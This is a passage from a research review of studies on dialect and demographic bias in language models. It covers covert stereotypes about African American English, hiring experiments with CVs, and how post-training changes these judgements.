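| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
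| RoBERTa | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| T5 | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

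The students of 1933 chose "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid" for African Americans. The models' associations with AAE matched that list best and each later list less well. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the words the models associated with AAE were even more negative than those of 1933. Hofmann and colleagues therefore describe the covert stereotypes as more negative than any recorded experimentally in people.

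That comparison is imperfect because the students described a named group, whereas the models described the writers of particular tweets. People reading the same tweets might have chosen harsher words than people asked about African Americans in general.

Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on human feedback. The other ten models linked AAE with much the same insults, so human feedback cannot have created the stereotypes in them. This is evidence against the rival explanation that post-training produces persona differences, at least for this kind of judgement.

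RoBERTa and T5, which were trained without human feedback, also had mostly positive overt associations. A gap between overt and covert stereotypes can therefore arise before human feedback, for example if the dialect and the group's name appear in different kinds of text. Filtering the training data could also contribute if it removes openly racist pages but leaves parodies of the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of AAE separately, including habitual "be" and "ain't", both of which appear in the first tenant's message. Each feature alone made the stereotypical adjectives more likely, and texts with a higher density of features had a stronger effect.

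### Jobs and verdicts

The same method works with occupations instead of adjectives. The models associated AAE least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige ratings, which came from a 2012 survey of Americans. On average, a job with an association score 0.1 higher was rated about 0.8 points lower on a nine-point scale.

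Singer, musician and comedian also ranked high for AAE, which Hofmann and colleagues connect with a common stereotype about African Americans. Deas and colleagues found lyrics and entertainment sites among the sources of AAE in C4, so a model could also learn the link from text that isn't hostile.

In two further experiments, the models acted as judges, and the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement. In the first, the defendant was accused of an unspecified crime, and the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases. Relative to SAE, the rates for AAE were about 11% higher for convictions and 21% higher for death sentences.

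These were not realistic trials, and Hofmann and colleagues do not present them as such. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, yet the models convicted even the SAE writers more often than not. The researchers inferred each verdict from the probabilities of two words, such as "acquitted" and "convicted", after correcting for how likely each word was without a tweet. The gaps show that dialect can change a decision when nothing else bears on it, but not how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

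### Is it dislike of anything nonstandard?

Hofmann and colleagues also ran the tests on texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on texts with artificial noise to check whether models are biased against any departure from SAE. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain the results for AAE.

The effect of model size supports the same conclusion. Larger models predicted AAE text better, but their covert stereotypes were stronger, even as their overt ones weakened. If the stereotypes came from unfamiliarity with AAE, models that predict it better should show weaker ones. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because it groups models from different families, and the largest size class seems to contain only GPT-3.5, which was also trained with human feedback. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that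 more exposure to the dialect would remove the prejudice.

None of these controls fully separates dialect from casualness. A tweet in AAE is usually informal, and translating it into SAE may also make it more formal. The noise control does not rule this out, because misspellings are not slang. The results for single grammatical features are better evidence, since a missing "is" changes the tone much less than a full rewrite does.

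### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured the strength of a stereotype as the average association score of the 1933 adjectives minus the average score of all the others, and its favourability as the weighted rating of the top five adjectives.

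| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | below 0.05 |
| Overt favourability | 0.221 | 1.047 | below 0.001 |
| Covert strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | 0.6 |

The overt stereotypes became weaker and much more favourable, but the covert ones did not change significantly. This matches the case where replies change only when the text names an identity, which is one row in the first section's table of possible post-training effects.

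A non-significant result does not rule out a real improvement, but the published figures limit its size. Based on the spread across the nine prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change in covert strength runs from about −0.02 to +0.09, so human feedback could have weakened the covert stereotypes by a sixth at most. The interval for the change in covert favourability is wider, from about −0.3 to +0.5, but even its upper end is well below the overt gain of 0.83.

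Human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, as Hofmann and colleagues conclude, but only because the overt stereotypes improved. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, which this comparison does not establish.

GPT-3.5 also differs from GPT-3 in more than human feedback. It was trained on newer data with more computer code, and it had supervised fine-tuning. Any of these differences could have affected either kind of stereotype. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and this version of GPT-3.5 from 2022, and developers have since used far more post-training.

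Still, there are reasons to expect this result. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets do not train a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers alike. Reward models may also add bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on AAE texts than on mainstream ones, and frequently gave AAE texts lower scores.

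### A controlled test on Llama 3

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the tuning themselves so that they could compare a model before and after it. They applied three kinds of preference tuning to separate copies of the base model Llama 3 8B. The first was DPO. The second, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), also learns from pairs of chosen and rejected replies, but does not compare the model to its original version during training. The third, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training favours replies that score above the average of the others.

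All three used Anthropic's public data showing which replies people found more helpful and less harmful. Barnhart and colleagues then repeated the matched guise tests and grouped the adjectives by favourability. In the table, a positive score means a stronger link with AAE. The last column is the score for unfavourable traits minus the score for favourable ones.

| Model | Unfavourable traits | Neutral traits | Favourable traits | Difference |
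|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 | 0.123 |
| With DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| With ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 | 0.235 |
| With RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 | 0.181 |

The base model linked AAE with both very good and very bad traits, which differs from what Hofmann and colleagues found in older models. Barnhart and colleagues say that some people might not call this a bias, although the model clearly treats the two dialects differently. Register might explain part of this pattern. Informal tweets may make everyday words more likely, and strongly good or bad traits tend to have everyday names, such as "kind" and "stupid", while the list's more neutral words include "ponderous" and "stolid".

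In Barnhart and colleagues' results, the link between AAE and unfavourable traits grew stronger under all three preference-tuning methods, by 72% with ORPO. DPO more than doubled the difference between unfavourable and favourable traits, and widened the gap between low-prestige and high-prestige jobs from about 0.10 to 0.43. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that preference tuning caused only marginal changes, and the general pattern did survive all three methods. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of the change is chance, but nothing in these figures suggests that the training reduced the covert bias.

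Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's assistant version, had much more post-training than the researchers could do themselves. Its unfavourable traits have the lowest association with AAE in the table, but its scores are also lower than the base model's for neutral and favourable traits. Unfavourable traits moved closer to neutral ones, while the difference between unfavourable and favourable traits rose from 0.12 to 0.18. Barnhart and colleagues suggest that Meta's training replaced one set of biases with another.

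### Changing the data and the starting point

The covert pattern remained when Barnhart and colleagues changed the preference data to a safety dataset from Peking University or to 200,000 examples from the preference data for OLMo. It also remained when they trained for three passes through Anthropic's data instead of one. When they used Mistral 7B as the base model, it started with a different pattern of associations and mostly kept it. Models from different developers can therefore have different covert biases before preference tuning, as one would expect if the biases come from pretraining.

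They also asked GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 of Anthropic's examples into AAE, since more AAE might help if a shortage of it had caused the bias. Training on the translations strengthened the association of traits with AAE on average, by 0.157 for paired tweets, but did not remove the underlying pattern. Because GPT-3.5 translated the user's message and both replies, the data still contained no comparison between the dialects. GPT-3.5 also linked AAE with laziness itself.

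A serious weakness of the experiment is that the training may have been too light to change much. Barnhart and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They scored the resulting models with two reward models. On the first, Llama 3's score rose from 0.062 to 0.071 with DPO and to 0.064 with RLOO, and did not improve with ORPO. Llama 3 Instruct, by comparison, scored 0.095. On the second, ORPO and RLOO made the scores slightly worse.

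The training also did not produce the improvement in overt stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5. All the models in the study had unfavourable overt associations with African Americans. Because the training left overt stereotypes negative, it is a poor test of whether covert ones are especially hard to remove. The overt measurements are also noisy, because they use only eight labels, such as "Black" and "Caucasian".

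### Whether earlier fine-tuning fixes the biases in place

Barnhart and colleagues also claim that supervised fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases, so that later preference tuning changes them less. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on 100,000 example replies before applying DPO, and applied DPO directly to another copy. They measured how far each trait's association had moved from the base model. With unpaired tweets, the changes varied far more across traits in the copy that skipped fine-tuning (variance 0.201) than in the copy that was fine-tuned first (0.005).

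If the claim is right, a bias that survives supervised fine-tuning will be harder to remove during preference tuning.

The paper's training settings suggest a simpler explanation. DPO used batches of 8 examples on the copy without fine-tuning and 16 on the fine-tuned copy, so the fine-tuned copy had half as many updates in one pass through the same data. The two runs also used different optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into changes in the weights. Mistral, which Barnhart and colleagues describe as more resistant to change than Llama 3, also had batches of 16.

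Their results for the strictest test, covert traits with paired tweets, are also inconsistent. In a table, they report an average change of 0.175 without fine-tuning and 0.053 with it, but in a plot caption they call this test the exception to the pattern. The claim may be true, but the experiment needs to be repeated with the same number of updates for both copies.

### Newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used a matched guise test on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to check whether recent assistants still show the stereotypes. It asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Unlike in the original method, the models gave their ratings openly.

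All three rated AAE tweets lower on good traits and higher on bad ones, even when they saw one tweet at a time. The effects were mostly small to moderate. The average difference in ratings was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences for articulateness, and below 0.2 for determination. Part of the effect may reflect ratings of the writing more than the writer, since Kondapally and colleagues asked about the content of each tweet. A model that rates AAE as less articulate is applying the standards of SAE, which is a different bias from associating the writer with laziness.

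Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes or no to questions about short texts in AAE and SAE. The table gives the average difference in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

| Judgement | AAE minus SAE | Models with a gap in this direction |
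|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Worth hiring | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 | 16 of 19 |
| Went to university | −6 | 14 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |

The two largest gaps probably reflect style more than character. When the answers were in AAE, the models almost never described the writer as an "educated speaker", but their estimates of whether the writer had been to university hardly changed. They seem to use "educated" partly as a label for SAE. The gaps in intelligence and self-discipline are harder to explain this way, and some models' descriptions of AAE writers were much more negative. Llama 4 Maverick described the writer as having been to prison for 22% of the AAE answers and none of the SAE answers. For drug use, the rates were 26.9% for AAE and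 0.4% for SAE.

The design limits how much we can conclude from the exact sizes of the gaps. Törnberg wrote only 15 introductions and 20 messages in each dialect, adding AAE features by rule, and gave the models ten texts at a time, usually a mixture of both dialects. Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison enlarges the bias, so the gaps might be smaller if the same models were given each text alone. The consistency across companies is still notable, especially as the same models favoured Black names in judgements of who was worth hiring.

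### German dialects and the effect of a label

Language models show a similar bias against German dialects, a setting without America's racial history. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations. Ten models assigned adjectives to the writer of one text or the other. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect stereotype, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for linking dialect with being uneducated, and 0.91 when it matched the writers with jobs that needed more or less education.

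Bui and colleagues also replaced the dialect texts with standard German that had about half its words garbled. The models were more biased against dialect than against the garbled text on every trait except friendliness. Larger models were again more biased than smaller ones from the same family in all 22 significant comparisons of their decisions about writers who used dialect.

The traits give some support to the hypothesis about web text. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as rural and less educated but friendly, and the models' decisions matched all three views. A general bias against unusual text would not explain why a model recommends the friendlier colleague to a Bavarian speaker. In the adjective task, however, the models more often described dialect speakers as unfriendly, so they only partly matched human opinion.

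Both papers report that an explicit label can increase the bias, and present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who named a race, while the newer studies named a dialect. Post-training could easily teach a model to avoid insulting Black people without teaching it anything about the words "Bavarian dialect". Even for AAE, the result depends on the setting. When Kondapally and colleagues showed the models one tweet at a time, naming the dialect slightly reduced the bias in Llama and DeepSeek.

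### The evidence on Claude Haiku 4.5

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) ran a small replication on Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*. They wrote 15 pairs of sentences, each with one in AAE and one in SAE, and asked each model to describe the writer with three words from a list that included "intelligent", "smart", "brilliant", "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". Claude chose 45 words for each dialect, of which 24 were negative for AAE and 5 for SAE. When it had to choose whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE sentences and 8 of the 15 SAE ones.

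Claude also suggested names such as Jamal, Deshawn and Tyrone for AAE writers but not for SAE writers, so it seems to have inferred race from the dialect. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly, it rarely guessed "Black" from AAE. Asking for names may therefore reveal more than asking about race directly, although the models and texts also differed.

The study is too small to rank the three models, and Ullasci and colleagues call it exploratory. Several of the pairs also differ in more than dialect. One AAE sentence adds "as hell", and another replaces fighting with "throw hands". In one pair, even the SAE sentence contains "ain't", so the two versions differ by a single dropped letter. The tasks also forced the models to choose between options such as engineer and janitor, without allowing "cannot tell" as an answer.

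Claude Haiku 4.5 was also among the 19 models that Törnberg tested, all of which rated AAE writers as less worth hiring. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. But neither study had access to the base model behind Claude, so they cannot show whether its post-training reduced the bias, left it unchanged or made it worse.

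## How alignment training changes judgements when identity is named

The texts in the dialect experiments did not state anyone's race. When a text does state a person's race, gender or disability, post-training can change the model's judgements in ways that the base model shows little sign of. These cases are the strongest evidence for the rival explanation, that post-training itself creates or enlarges demographic differences.

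Researchers in this area often use "alignment" to mean all of post-training, not just safety tuning, because they compare base models with finished assistants.

### Choosing between two CVs

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 20 post-trained language models and nine base models choose between job candidates in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from government data on the skills, education and experience the job requires, and wrote a CV for each. They made eight versions of every CV, which differed only in a block of personal information giving the candidate's gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and whether the candidate reported a disability.

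Each model saw 400 pairs of CVs per occupation, or 70,800 in all, and answered "1" or "2". The two candidates in a pair always had different qualifications and often differed in demographics too. Wang and colleagues separated the two influences with a logistic regression, which, leaving out a small term for the order of the CVs, has the form

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ β × (difference in demographics) + Σ δ × (difference in qualifications)

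Each β is the weight of one demographic attribute, and each δ is the weight of one qualification. A β of zero means the attribute makes no difference between otherwise equal candidates.

Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Disability hurt candidates on average, though it helped them in some models. Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their base versions and report that post-training increased the advantage by 396% for women and 413% for Black candidates, and the disability penalty by 152%.

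The weights behind these percentages are small. The table converts them into the chance that a model picks the first of two equally qualified candidates.

| Choice | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman over man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black over White candidate | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled over non-disabled candidate | 49.1% | 47.8% |

Human employers behave differently from the models. Wang and colleagues took their main benchmark from an analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. Women received 4% more positive responses than men, Black applicants 32% fewer than White ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than others. The corresponding figures for the post-trained models were 13% more, 9% more and 6% fewer. The sizes are not strictly comparable, since an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the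 models had to pick one. Human studies also vary a lot, and one large study of Fortune 500 firms found a racial gap of only about 9%. But the models clearly don't reproduce the racial discrimination found in people. Even the base models slightly favoured Black candidates, so if web text contains employers' prejudice, the models did not simply copy it in this task.

When a CV listed no work experience, the advantage that post-trained models gave women fell by nearly half, and the disability penalty almost doubled. Wang and colleagues compare this with statistical discrimination, in which employers who lack information about an applicant rely on what they expect of the applicant's group.

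### What "amplifies" measures

The base models barely responded to anything on the CVs. The regression explained almost none of their choices (a pseudo-R² of about 0, which is no better than guessing) but a good part of the post-trained models' choices (0.29). Post-training also raised the weight of every qualification, by 235% for technology skills and up to 352% for education.

A model that chooses almost at random gives a small weight to everything. If training only made its choices less random, all the weights, including those on demographics, would grow by the same factor. The percentages would then look dramatic even though the model's priorities had not changed.

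Dividing one weight by another removes the common factor. In the base models, being a woman added 0.0255 to the log odds and a year of work experience added 0.0938, so being a woman had the same effect as 3.3 months of experience. After post-training, the weights were 0.1263 and 0.3994, which makes the effect equal to 3.8 months. The table gives the same comparison for the other attributes, and its last column gives the range across all five qualifications in the regression.

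| Attribute | Growth of its weight | Worth in experience, base | Worth in experience, post-trained | Change relative to qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5.0 times | +3.3 months | +3.8 months | up 10% to 48% |
| Black | 5.1 times | +2.4 months | +2.9 months | up 14% to 53% |
| Disabled | 2.5 times | −4.4 months | −2.6 months | down 25% to 44% |

The weights for qualifications rose between 3.4 and 4.5 times, so most of the fivefold growth in the weights for women and Black candidates is shared with qualifications. The weights for these two groups grew somewhat faster, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could explain the difference. The disability penalty shrank relative to every qualification, and for most qualifications the change is too large to attribute to chance.

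Post-training amplifies the effect of demographics when two candidates have the same qualifications. That matters to an applicant who loses a job because of a disability, regardless of how much weight the model gives to grades. But the evidence that demographics take up a larger share of the decision is weak for gender and race, and for disability it suggests a smaller share. A disabled candidate with three extra months of experience would on average beat a non-disabled rival in the post-trained models, but would lose in the base models.

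Base models seem neutral here only because their choices were close to random. Qualifications had little effect on those choices, and relative to that effect, all three preferences were already present, in the same directions as after alignment training and at similar or greater strength. A small gap in a base model is therefore poor evidence that pretraining left no bias, as the results of Itzhak and colleagues also suggested.

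### What looks new after training

One result is hard to explain as a weak preference becoming stronger. Wang and colleagues also let the effect of gender vary with the share of women in each occupation. In the base models, at average pay and employment, the weight for being a woman was close to zero (−0.002) in the occupations with the fewest women and about 0.05 in those with the most. One would expect this if the models had learned from text which jobs women do.

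Multiplying that pattern by four would give a weight of about zero in the most male-dominated jobs and about 0.21 in the most female-dominated ones. The post-trained models had weights of about 0.11 and 0.15. The advantage in male-dominated jobs is new, while the occupational stereotype did not grow, even though the models gave far more weight to everything else. I think this is more informative than the 396%, because it suggests that post-training added a general preference for women rather than only amplifying an existing one.

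### A second test, with names

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports a similar comparison on ten model families, but with race and gender signalled by names and age by graduation year. Post-training raised the callback rate by about 1.5 percentage points for Black candidates and 1.1 points for women. The equivalent changes in Wang and colleagues' matched pairs are 1.9 and 2.5 points, so the effects reported as "413%" and "1.5 points" are similar in size.

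A few models account for most of these shifts. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 were 7.1 and 6.5 points less likely to choose Black candidates, and post-training brought both gaps close to zero. When Bone and colleagues excluded those two models, they found no significant change for race. Without Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points, the change for gender fell to 0.5 points.

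The more consistent change was a penalty for age. Post-training lowered the callback rate of candidates over 45 by 3.6 points relative to those under 35, and eight of the ten model families showed a drop. Intermediate versions of Olmo 3 suggest that the penalty came from supervised fine-tuning, which was also the stage that most increased the model's sensitivity to qualifications. Across all ten families, the share of variation in callbacks explained by demographics was 1.5% before post-training and 1.6% after, while the share explained by qualifications rose from 9.3% to 16.5%. This supports the view that the main effect of post-training is to make models more sensitive to qualifications.

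Gender and race effects in the same direction are also common among finished assistants. Across six models, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 race or ethnicity biases, all favouring the minority group. It raises the possibility that safety training overcorrects, but notes that testing this would require either a comparison with base models or a wider range of jobs, since its hiring task covered only software engineers. The study by Wang and colleagues has both, and its results for women in male-dominated jobs are consistent with overcorrection. However, these results cannot show that safety tuning is responsible, because the post-trained models also went through every other part of post-training.

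### The safety data of Olmo 3

To find out why disability differed from the other attributes, Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose data is fully public. They used language models to classify the 110,295 safety examples in its supervised fine-tuning data, about 5% of the total, and checked samples of the labels against human judgements.

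Similar shares of the examples mentioned gender (5.8%), race (5.1%) and disability (4.6%). But among examples about how people in a group are or should be treated, disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, those figures were 34% and 40%.

The proposed explanation is that models learned to favour the groups whose equality is defended most in the data. That is plausible, but the audit compares only three attributes in one dataset, and their frequencies don't fully match the behaviour. Race appears more often than gender in both of the stricter categories, yet women gained the larger advantage. The explanation also assumes that post-training treated disability worst. If all the weights had grown as much as the typical qualification, the disability penalty would have reached about 0.14, but it was 0.09.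 Retraining Olmo 3 with more examples about disability would test the explanation directly.

The researchers also changed one label on a CV, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this moved the activations of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 towards choosing that candidate. They did this at each layer of the base and post-trained versions, then subtracted the base result from the post-trained one. The difference was almost zero in the early layers. By the final layer, it was +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability.

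Averaged over all layers, the shift was positive even for disability (+0.049), though smaller than for gender (+0.094) or race (+0.184). Disability also had the lowest shift in two other models. These measurements locate the change in the later layers but explain little else, because activations in the final layer nearly determine the answer and so add little information beyond the behaviour itself.

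### Word-association tests

A hiring form that states someone's race makes it obvious that race is at issue. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a less obvious test, so they adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with social groups. In their version, the model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word.

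The researchers score the answers by adding the share of each kind of word that received the stereotypical label, then subtracting 1. If a model assigns "Ben" to six of seven office words and "Julia" to three of seven wedding words, the score is 6/7 + 3/7 − 1, or 0.29. A score of 1 means every word received the stereotypical label, 0 means there is no pattern, and −1 means every word received the opposite label.

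GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. On one, it correctly answered in 98% of the ambiguous cases that it had too little information. But when Bai and colleagues asked it to label pleasant and unpleasant words "white" or "black", it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black". Across eight post-trained models, they found significant biases for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The racial biases were strongest for the word "black", weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. The models never refused the word task but refused about 20% of a related set of decisions.

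In those decisions, the model had to divide two options between two people. For example, when GPT-4 was asked which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial job, it tended to choose the Black candidate for the secretarial job. This seems to conflict with the hiring study, but here the model had no real qualifications to go on and had to give each person a different job. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, so the form of the question can matter as much as whether it names a group.

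The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But in this analysis GPT-4 paired the words and then made the decision in the same prompt, so the pairings may have influenced the decision.

The study did not test base versions of these models, so its results do not show whether post-training made the associations stronger. Larger models tended to score higher. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical settings, found the same pattern, with scores of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for a very small Qwen3 model. Larger models may have learned stronger stereotypes, or smaller models may score lower because they are worse at the sorting task. A model that cannot do the task will label words more or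 less at random and score near zero. Similarly, a base model that ignores CVs will look fair.

Newer models still show these associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the test with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

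Reasoning weakened the link between race and guilt the most, and the link between skin-tone words and negative words the least. Apsel and Jones suggest that the skin-tone link changed least because "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people. Reasoning also left associations between non-social words unchanged. Both results would make sense if some models correct only the associations they classify as stereotypes.

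### When "black" might be a colour

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea on base and post-trained Llama 3 70B, using 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. The implicit prompt in each pair gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and asked it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The explicit prompt asked whether it agreed that one colour word was more related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman".

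| Prompt | Base | Post-trained | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training thus nearly removed the explicit bias and greatly increased the implicit one. But the base model agreed with 49.6% of statements, about what random answers would produce, so that figure may not reflect a bias. On the implicit prompts, the log odds of the stereotypical pairing rose about fourfold, from 0.58 to 2.36, which could happen if a weak preference became more consistent.

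When told to treat black and white purely as colours, the post-trained model made the stereotypical pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same rate as before. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the rate fell to 38.5%, so the model slightly favoured the Black names.

Sun and colleagues propose that post-training made the model "race blind". They suggest that when the context is ambiguous, the model reads "black" as a colour, which does not trigger the safeguards that would otherwise stop it from completing a racial stereotype.

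They looked for evidence in the smaller Llama 3 8B using activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. They inserted the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. They then subtracted the change in the probability of "race" from the change in the probability of "color", so a positive score means the activation shifted the model towards interpreting the word as a colour.

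| Source of the activation | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", no context | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The post-trained model treated the ambiguous words just like colours and treated names as racial. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's scores as evidence that it was aware of both meanings. But its scores were close to zero even for names, so it may instead have been bad at answering the question.

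Sun and colleagues used a method less open to this objection. They had the models describe their own activations in plain language. On implicit prompts, the post-trained model gave 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model, which had evidently represented race. But the post-trained model also gave 60% fewer such descriptions on explicit prompts, where its bias was low, so the number of these descriptions alone does not determine how biased the answer is.

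Interventions provide the best support for the mechanism. When the researchers replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt clearly about race, the implicit bias of the post-trained 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered it to 42.4%. Changes to early layers worked better than changes to late ones, as expected if the model determines a word's meaning early on. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because many of the example replies discussed discrimination and may have trained the model to detect it more generally.

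It is also unclear whether the 91.4% measures racial bias. English links black with gloom and white with purity in many contexts unrelated to people, and the result for plain colours suggests that the model relied on these links. Sun and colleagues count as bias any pairing that a reader could plausibly take as racial. By that definition the bias is real, but it is not evidence that the model judges Black people more negatively, and the result for names suggests that it does not.

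### Why named and implied identity can give opposite results

The same training can therefore favour a group when a text names it and strengthen a stereotype when the text only hints at it. A simple formula shows how. Let A be the association that a cue carries from pretraining, and let C be a correction that the model learns in post-training. Let r, from 0 to 1, be how far the model treats the text as being about a social group, and let k be how strongly it acts on what it has learned:

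judgement = k × (A + r × C)

Suppose A is −0.1, which is slightly unfavourable. The base model has no correction and a k of 1, so its judgement is −0.1. Post-training raises k to 4 and adds a correction of 0.15. If the text names the group, r is 1 and the judgement becomes +0.2. If the model doesn't recognise that the text concerns a group, r is 0 and the judgement becomes −0.4. The same training causes both changes, and testing only one kind of cue would be misleading about the other.

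The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a model computes anything like this. The value of A also depends on the cue, because the word "black" next to "grenade" and the label "Black or African American" on a CV appear in different kinds of text. But the formula fits the results for Llama 3, and it changes the assumption in the first section's table that post-training brings the named group level with everyone else. In the hiring study, post-training put women and Black candidates ahead of the others.

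Most of these tests also concern a third person, such as a job applicant, rather than the user. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied users who stated their identity while asking professional questions. They found a direction in the activations of three post-trained models that represents the user's expertise, and steering along it changed the complexity of the replies. Stating a race or gender moved the activations along this direction, in ways that varied by model, but hardly changed the reading level of the replies. Stating a high or low income changed both. An even-handed reply to a user who names an identity therefore does not show that the model has stopped drawing conclusions from it.

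It is less clear that race blindness explains the covert stereotypes about AAE. The word "black" has a second meaning unrelated to race, but the first tenant's "be cutting" does not. Claude Haiku 4.5 could connect the dialect with race when asked to suggest names, but it is unknown whether that connection was active when it judged the writers' jobs. Researchers could find out by applying the patching method to activations from AAE and SAE texts and checking whether making race more prominent reduces or worsens the bias.

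## How each stage of post-training changes replies to dialect speakers

A chatbot that answers both tenants in Standard American English seems to treat them alike, at least in how it talks to them. Training could have taught the model to ignore how its users write, or it could have made the model less likely to match some users' writing than others'. In the second case, matching was already so rare that the difference never shows in the replies. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tried to distinguish these explanations by measuring both the replies and how each training stage changed the probability of particular replies.

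The researchers followed ten open lineages, each made up of a base model and the versions its developers released after each stage of post-training. Six are OLMo models, three are Tülu models, and one is Zephyr. Successive versions differ by one stage, so a change between them comes from that stage. The researchers could not use the base models behind the three Tülu lineages, so only the other seven show the effect of the first stage.

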